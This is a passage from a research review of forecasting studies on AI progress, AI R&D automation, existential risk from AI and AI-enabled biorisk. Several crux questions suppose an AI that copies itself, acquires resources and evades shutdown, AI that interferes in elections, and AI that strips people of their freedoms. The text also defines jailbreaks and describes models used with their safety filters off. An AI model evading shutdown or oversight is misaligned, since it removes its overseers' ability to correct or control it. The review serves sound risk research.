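Neither the workshop nor the interviews produced probabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, collected probabilities in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The study defined "expert" more loosely than the interviews did. All eight experts had some experience forecasting AI, but only five had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine-learning research.

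The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. The organizers measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This is a very high bar because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown fourfold a year, to take an invented figure, it would have to grow 4 × 4 × 4, or 64-fold, a year.

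The experts gave this a median probability of 20 percent and the superforecasters 8 percent. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had achieved certain results by 2027. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. If AI beat people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, neither group's forecast would change much, since many participants already expected that. METR conclude that results on the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

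That is true only if AI succeeds. A person's forecast for an event A has to be consistent with their forecasts for the cases in which a condition C is and isn't met:

P(A) = P(C) × P(A | C) + P(not C) × P(A | not C)

Forecasters who would move closer together if an event happened can move further apart if it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups give AI a 30 percent chance of success on the month-long projects. The superforecasters' 8 percent must then be the weighted average of 18 percent if AI succeeds and about 4 percent if it fails. The experts' forecast would be about 20 percent in both cases. Success would therefore shrink the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and failure would widen it to about 16. Group medians don't have to follow this averaging rule exactly.

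It is puzzling that the experts would barely raise their forecast on learning that AI could do a month of original research better than people. Either they already considered that capability very likely, or they thought acceleration depended mainly on something else. If a panel of specialists agreed on the broader claim that AI could replace human researchers, however, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more skeptical even then.

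The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about societal outcomes. METR asked about four extreme ones, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each, the experts' median forecast was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. When asked to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so they remained far apart.

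The rationales explain some of this. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on the first assumption and doubted the second, because they expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder such a change. Some of the gap may therefore come from different readings of the condition, even though it was carefully defined. METR describe some of the summary figures as fragile, because there were 18 participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

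### What each format revealed and missed

The workshop was the best of the three at uncovering people's models. Participants could object when someone misread their argument, and the organizers noticed how often this happened. But it left no record of how strongly anyone held a view and didn't test the organizers' claim that new data might fail to settle the dispute.

The pilot did test something close to that claim, and its result was more hopeful for one question. The workshop focused mostly on whether research would accelerate, and treated the effects on the wider world as an additional dispute. In the pilot, the disagreement was greatest about those wider effects. Experts and superforecasters were 12 points apart on acceleration, but the experts' probabilities for the societal outcomes were at least 36 times the superforecasters'. The pilot had different participants, though, and METR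 didn't sort them by their models of AI research, so nobody knows whether believers in bottlenecks gave lower numbers than believers in compounding growth.

In the interviews, people revealed things they may be reluctant to say in front of colleagues, such as an academic's fear of ridicule. The interviews also showed that worry about automation and belief in an explosion are separate views. The drawback is that interviewees did not respond to one another, so a company researcher could dismiss academics as out of touch, and an academic could dismiss company forecasts as salesmanship, without hearing a reply.

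Combining the methods would be a fairly easy improvement. Organizers could ask each workshop participant how likely they consider each of the four models, then collect conditional forecasts before and after the discussion. That would show whether participants' views of the models explain their forecasts and whether discussion changes those forecasts.

### What companies have disclosed since

In 2025 almost all the evidence about automation inside companies was anecdotal. At the workshop, one company employee described using AI to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. By September 2026 two companies had published figures for several of the proposed indicators.

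Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, under human supervision. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report a figure of 1 percent for March in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Claude's share of R&D is the "size and sophistication of tasks" indicator that the workshop considered valuable but hard to collect. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so its exact value calls for caution, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

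The rise in AI's share of the work still doesn't show which of the four models is right. This bears out the organizers' warning about new data. People who expect compounding growth will see a share rising quickly toward 100 percent. Those who expect bottlenecks can answer that AI has taken over the easy quarter of the work. If AI did that quarter instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. Those who expect a fizzle never denied that the share would rise, and those who expect human tasks to expand will want to know whether August's list of tasks was longer than March's.

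OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labor. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These figures show how much work AI does, but not how important that work is. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This fits the distinction many interviewees drew between ideas and execution, though people may also have chosen to set the goals themselves.

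Other figures suggest progress on the harder side of that distinction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. The experiment provides evidence about research judgment, for which the workshop had found no benchmark, but it covers only single decisions at selected moments, a much narrower task than directing a research program.

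The length of tasks that AI can complete has also grown quickly. Interviewees who mentioned this measure put it at one or two hours in 2025, and one thought that reaching 40 hours might take another five doublings. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that METR had found that one of Anthropic's models could work for at least 16 hours. That is three or four of the five doublings in less than a year.

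The overall pace of research has increased less than one might expect from these numbers. Claude was writing over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. METR (2026) offers some reasons for the difference in a July note on Anthropic. AI may write longer code than people do for the same purpose, and much of the extra code may have little value, since nobody would have bothered to write it before. Research also needs computing power, not only labor. The note's author guesses that overall progress would double only when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive.

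Researchers' impressions have proved a weak substitute for such measurements, although the workshop rated them as easy to collect and valuable. In early 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous research. The company then judged their abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff members, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. METR (2026) ran its own survey on how much AI had increased people's speed and the value of their work, and warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

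Better access to evidence helps only to a limited extent. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators examined confidential evidence. Anthropic then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. As a result, the public can't check much of the reasoning behind the published conclusions. Even with access to the evidence, METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

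### How far agreement has spread

Chan and colleagues' paper, published in September 2026, adds some agreement to the workshop's findings. Its 22 authors include the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They agree that AI could automate most AI research within a few years, that an intelligence explosion might follow, and that governments should prepare urgently. The workshop's participants had considered preparation worthwhile but did not strongly favor any particular policy. Chan and colleagues set three priorities: gaining visibility into companies' automation of AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and helping society adapt to one. As part of the second, they propose that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period.

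Senior academics and company scientists signed the same text, so the divide in the interviews isn't universal. This doesn't show that the divide has closed, because people who disagreed with the argument had no reason to become authors. The authors include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who had already written about how automation could cause an explosion, but not Kapoor or Narayanan. Support for transparency is broader. It appears in the workshop report, the *Common Ground* article, the interviews and this paper, although the first two share several participants, so they aren't independent.

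The paper also defines the dispute between compounding growth and a fizzle more precisely, in terms of r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1, because the automated workforce then grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates rely on limited historical data and simplified models, and Chan and colleagues describe the uncertainty as substantial.

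To improve them, researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. The workshop had listed R&D spending as an indicator without marking it as either easy or valuable. The paper is less helpful on the bottleneck model. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes the remaining human tasks, but they acknowledge having no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

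## Forecasters and experts trying to persuade each other about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for changing one another's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster by 2100. The studies of AI research, which looked much less far ahead, gathered arguments and forecasts but didn't reward persuasion. The institute ran a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive collaboration in 2023. In a separate series of interviews, it looked for nearer events that would change people's estimates of the risk.

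### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. The invitation, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said teams would write explanations to persuade others to change their views "in the right direction". *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

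Rewarding people for improving others' accuracy discourages them from trying to win arguments with a bad case. But organizers can measure accuracy only once a question has an answer, so nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for a new generation of tournaments, says that long-term debates tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh conflicting claims. Organizers can instead ask participants to predict one another's forecasts and check those predictions immediately. This tests whether participants know what others believe, though, and those beliefs may be wrong.

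The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12 and 2.13 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other to change its forecasts much over four months of discussion. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear war and disease, but the gap was much wider for AI.

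The groups were often closer on near-term questions. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

### How accurate the near-term forecasts were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong?*, the Institute compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The probabilities both groups gave to the actual results show that they had underestimated AI.

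| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so together they may favor the experts by little more than a single result would, at about 4 to 1.

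Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

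Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions.

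The medians of participants' forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Organizers can take a median without any discussion, so the improved accuracy doesn't show that exchanging arguments helped.

The Institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would indicate whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero. But the accuracy scores combine AI with energy, nuclear weapons and other subjects, so someone who predicted the AI results well but misjudged the price of hydrogen could get an average score. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent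 chance and superforecasters 1 percent.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

Some readers thought the tournament wasn't a fair test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The Institute designed its 2023 project partly to test such objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and Rosenberg and Karger (2025) published a version in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

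The Institute recruited 11 "skeptics" from tournament participants who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. To recruit this group, the Institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. It expected the concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

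For eight weeks the participants wrote forecasts and debated them on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Persuasion explains only part of these small changes. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public, which followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 that spring. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another made a change only to correct a typing error.

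A few people did change their estimates in response to arguments or evidence. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 22.9 to 17.5 percent after learning that *Homo sapiens*' record of wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had assumed. One skeptic raised theirs from 0.4 to 1.1 percent after thinking about a dangerous period when AI systems would be gaining control but not yet clearly superior to people.

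### Scoring a question by what its answer would teach

The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability that an event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. The organizers then calculated each participant's implied probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

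A question's value of information is the amount that a person expects its answer to change their forecast. If U is the catastrophe and C is the possible crux, the formula is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old probability p, using logarithms to base 10:

D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

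Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28 percent if that happened. If it didn't, her forecast would have to fall to 15.7 percent, because the two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average 20 percent. D is about 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

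This number means little without a comparison. The best imaginable question would tell Alice whether the catastrophe will happen, and would be worth 0.217 to her:

maximum VOI = −[0.2 log 0.2 + 0.8 log 0.8]

Her question therefore scores 2.1 percent of the maximum value, close to the scores of the concerned group's better questions. That looks small for an answer that would move her forecast by 4 or 8 points, partly because D grows roughly with the square of the change, so a question that moved her half as far would score about a quarter as much.

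Dramatic events also score low if people think they are very unlikely. The median skeptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but gave such disasters only a 0.25 percent chance. Several popular topics had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4 percent a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

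Among the questions resolving by 2030, each group would learn most from its own side changing its mind. For skeptics, the top question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates. The median skeptic wouldn't change their estimate if that happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think people treat a change of mind among those they trust as a sign that convincing new evidence exists.

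### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

Both sides can learn a lot from the answer to a question without moving closer together, so the organizers also calculated a "value of discrimination", the expected reduction in disagreement between two people. It is highest when people agree on what an event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. For example, one person might give extinction a 1 percent chance and another 40 percent, although both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 percent if it didn't. In 2030 they would almost agree, whether or not that growth had happened.

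The best real question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, 49 would have their disagreement reduced most by this question. For the median pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael, the calculated reduction was small.

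| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15 percent chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5 percent. The organizers combined these into 22 percent using the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point (4.6 percent) less than the current gap.

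The published figure is 5.35 percent because the organizers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. For two forecasts a and b, their measure is equivalent to:

disagreement = (a − b) × [log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))]

This is 0.493 now, and would rise to 0.696 if evaluators found the abilities and fall to 0.401 if they didn't. The expected value is about 0.466, roughly 5 percent lower than today.

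Blake's forecast would hardly change whether or not evaluators found the abilities. If they did, Yael would become more worried and the gap would grow, so all the expected convergence comes from Yael becoming less worried if they found nothing. Skeptics' forecasts are also so low that they can't expect large increases without contradicting themselves. Someone who now says 0.1 percent can give at most a one-in-ten chance of later saying 1 percent or more, because the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by probability, has to equal their present one.

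Even if the event happened, the median skeptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the median concerned participant at 25 percent. These figures would be the same if the two sides disagreed only about what AI would be able to do by 2030. Part of the difference may come from participants imagining different events. An AI could evade shutdown by renting servers from several companies or by breaking into guarded data centers, and people who already think AI is dangerous may imagine the more alarming case. But some concerned participants would find a positive result reassuring, because it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time.

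Another possible crux was whether AI would be responsible for solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20 percent chance and the median concerned participant 10 percent. According to their conditional forecasts, such a solution would do almost nothing to narrow the disagreement, because the median probability of catastrophe would remain where it stood at the end of the project, at 0.12 percent among skeptics and 20 percent among concerned participants.

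### Interviews that searched for better questions

The participants may have missed the best cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another search for cruxes, based on interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would help reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that they considered at least 10 percent likely and that would significantly change this estimate. For some events, they estimated the probability assuming that an earlier event had happened, so the events formed a branching tree.

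The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome. One asks whether AI systems will take away people's basic freedoms by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems stopped at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then supplied the forecasts needed to calculate each question's value of information. The team compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. The highest-scoring new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectively, averaged 6.34 percent of the maximum value, compared with 0.28 percent for the best platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average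 nine times as informative as the platform ones (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison shows that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is about extinction. It doesn't show that interviews are the best way to find good questions, because the platforms weren't looking for questions of this kind. The eight raters were also relatively skeptical about AI risk, so the ranking shows which questions would be informative to skeptics. Even the best question would reduce their uncertainty by only slightly more than 6 percent. The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

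The conditional forecasts are fragile. Experts in the interview project would more than double their estimate of the probability of extinction if AI systems took away people's freedoms in the ways described. A reader asked why the estimate would rise, since such a shock might push governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration, which included many of the same people, would become less worried after escalating disasters, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

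That second result depended on how long people thought. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe following such disasters at 37 percent. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17 percent, with individual answers ranging from 6 to 90 percent. Any score calculated from such answers could change greatly if people thought longer.

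### Why so few people changed their minds

Lack of time is the least convincing explanation. Participants in the collaboration spent far longer on the subject than survey respondents do, and at the end each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. The organizers asked the skeptics to read the case for worrying about AI and arranged sessions with AI risk experts for them, but the skeptics' views changed little after 80 hours. The concerned participants spent less than half as many hours on the project. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper understanding may take longer, so more time might still help.

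The way participants were chosen explains the size of the gap between the groups better than it explains why the gap persisted. In the tournament, the experts' median for AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. At the start of the collaboration, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe was 250 times the skeptics', largely because the Institute had chosen people for their opposing views. The definitions also differed, but not nearly enough to explain the larger gap. The Institute hadn't chosen tournament participants for their views, and they didn't converge either. Nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, so neither project can separate the effect of someone's profession from the effect of their opinions. Recruiting worried superforecasters and more unworried AI researchers would help to separate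 them.

There is better evidence that the groups had different underlying views of what happens after AI becomes very capable. The organizers asked about "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people at thinking tasks in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas. They also asked about severe harm from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

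| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No severe harm in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but their estimates of when it would take over from people differed by four centuries. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. If the skeptics are right, events before 2030 will provide little evidence about the eventual danger, which is consistent with the low scores of the near-term cruxes.

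However, the participants had more than two models of AI risk, and both groups were divided over what rapid economic growth would mean. When asked about the world economy growing by over 15 percent in a single year by 2070, ten participants said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no effect. Some thought such growth would prove that humans could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show how powerful AI had become.

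The groups also disagreed about where the burden of proof lay. Skeptics thought extinction required a long chain of unlikely events, while many concerned participants thought survival required a long chain of successes. If four things must all happen for AI to destroy humanity, and each has a 20 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. If four things must all go right for humanity to survive, and each has a 95 percent chance, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Each calculation seems cautious to the person making it, and although the figures are invented, the results are close to the two groups' medians.

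This difference affected what participants counted as evidence. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in theory, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 2 percent, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. Skeptics were more interested in demonstrations, such as an AI interfering in an election on its own. This suggests that agreeing in advance on which experiments to run would achieve more than further debate over theory, although Rosenberg and colleagues inferred these attitudes from a small number of forecasts and comments.

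Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence to support what they already believe when they don't expect to be proved wrong. In the tournament, participants who were very worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. People who think AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans would also forecast this way, so the pattern is weak evidence of bias. The same participants also overestimated how worried others were. Their view of AI doesn't explain that error, so it is a better reason to suspect that they had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

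## Near-term conditional questions about AI and biological risk

In the debates about extinction, few events before 2030 seemed likely to change many minds. Near-term questions have had more practical results when they concerned a narrower danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of how large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Biologists have long been able to modify viruses, but working out why an experiment failed takes experience. TIME reported that safety experts had long seen this troubleshooting as a significant obstacle for terrorist groups. AI that can troubleshoot as well as a specialist might remove that obstacle.

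### From a test score to a recommendation

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents first gave the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then made conditional forecasts for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting experiments. Respondents also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk in a scenario where AI had enabled many non-experts to make a living influenza virus.

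| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

The first kind of safeguard would require AI companies to protect their most advanced models against "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety rules. They would also have to keep the models' weights private, because anyone who has the weights can run a model without the company's protections. The second kind would be laws in major economies that require companies that make custom genetic material to screen customers and orders for anything suspicious. In July 2025, TIME noted that these companies had no legal duty to do this.

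Respondents gave the 0.4 percent figure for the influenza scenario, so it is a reduction from 1.25 percent, not 1.5 percent. The safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths.

A government that knows only the 0.3 percent estimate can't tell whether AI affects the risk, let alone whether to regulate AI, inspect laboratories or stockpile vaccines. The conditional forecasts provide a result to watch for, an estimate of how much it would matter, and a comparison of the risk with and without particular laws. They can also be used to estimate benefits roughly. Cutting the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year (0.0085 × 100,000), which a government can compare with the cost of screening orders.

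The benefit could be much larger, because 100,000 deaths was only the minimum for an epidemic to count. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar risk with an explicit model based on historical cases, expert judgments and the frequency of comparable events. In one scenario, AI helps people plan attacks and raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. This increase is also 0.85 percentage points, but GovAI equates it to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that the average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar median forecasts.

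Conditional forecasts also suit policies that governments prepare in advance and activate when AI reaches a threshold. Lee (2026), in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, proposes an "if-then" strategy of this kind, which matches hazardous capabilities with responses. This spares officials from predicting when AI will reach each threshold, a task the survey respondents did badly.

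### AI had met the condition within months

Most respondents thought AI wouldn't match the top team of virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model already could. The Institute thought AI had probably met another of the conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

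This error about timing doesn't refute the conditional forecasts. By the averaging rule that also limited the extinction skeptics, anyone whose forecast would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if the condition were met can have given that condition at most a 20 percent chance. The respondents' baseline may therefore have been low partly because they didn't expect AI to pass the test so soon. By their own conditional forecasts, o3's result should have raised their estimates to about 1.5 percent. TIME drew that conclusion, writing in its headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

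But people who misjudged how soon AI would pass the test may also have misjudged what passing would mean. The Institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their forecasts had risen as they had predicted. A later survey, with a different mix of respondents, gives some reason to doubt it. o3's result was public by then, but the median forecast for a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 percent. Some respondents may not have heard about o3, and others may have counted on safeguards. People may also say they would react to a test result more strongly than they really do.

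### Predicting a laboratory trial

That later survey accompanied an experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus. The AI group could use o3 and other leading models with their safety filters turned off. Because assignment was random, a large difference between the groups would be good evidence of AI's effect.

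The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Before the results were known, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict this share. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the outcome.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
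|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The overall median for the AI group implied that about 21 people would finish, but only 4 did. The overall median for the internet group implied that 9 would finish, and 5 did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

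The superforecasters came closest, but the evidence that they are better at this is weak. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested between groups of respondents was statistically significant, although the three groups came out in the same order in more than three-quarters of repeated random samples of the respondents. The evidence also comes from a single trial.

The virologists' main mistake was to expect far too many beginners to succeed even without AI, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is to start. Their median forecast rose from 30 percent without AI to 40 percent with it, an increase of a third, while the superforecasters' median doubled from 8 to 16 percent. The virologists thus predicted a smaller relative benefit from AI, so their medians were no worse than the superforecasters' on how much AI helps, which is the question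 that matters most for AI policy.

### A test score is not a laboratory skill

The AI group had access to the same model that matched a top team of virologists on a test, but still finished no more often than people without AI. Critics had warned earlier about this gap between test performance and practical help. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology, and called for more rigorous studies.

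AI helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests may overstate how useful AI is to beginners, because experts write the questions in technical language and a beginner may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

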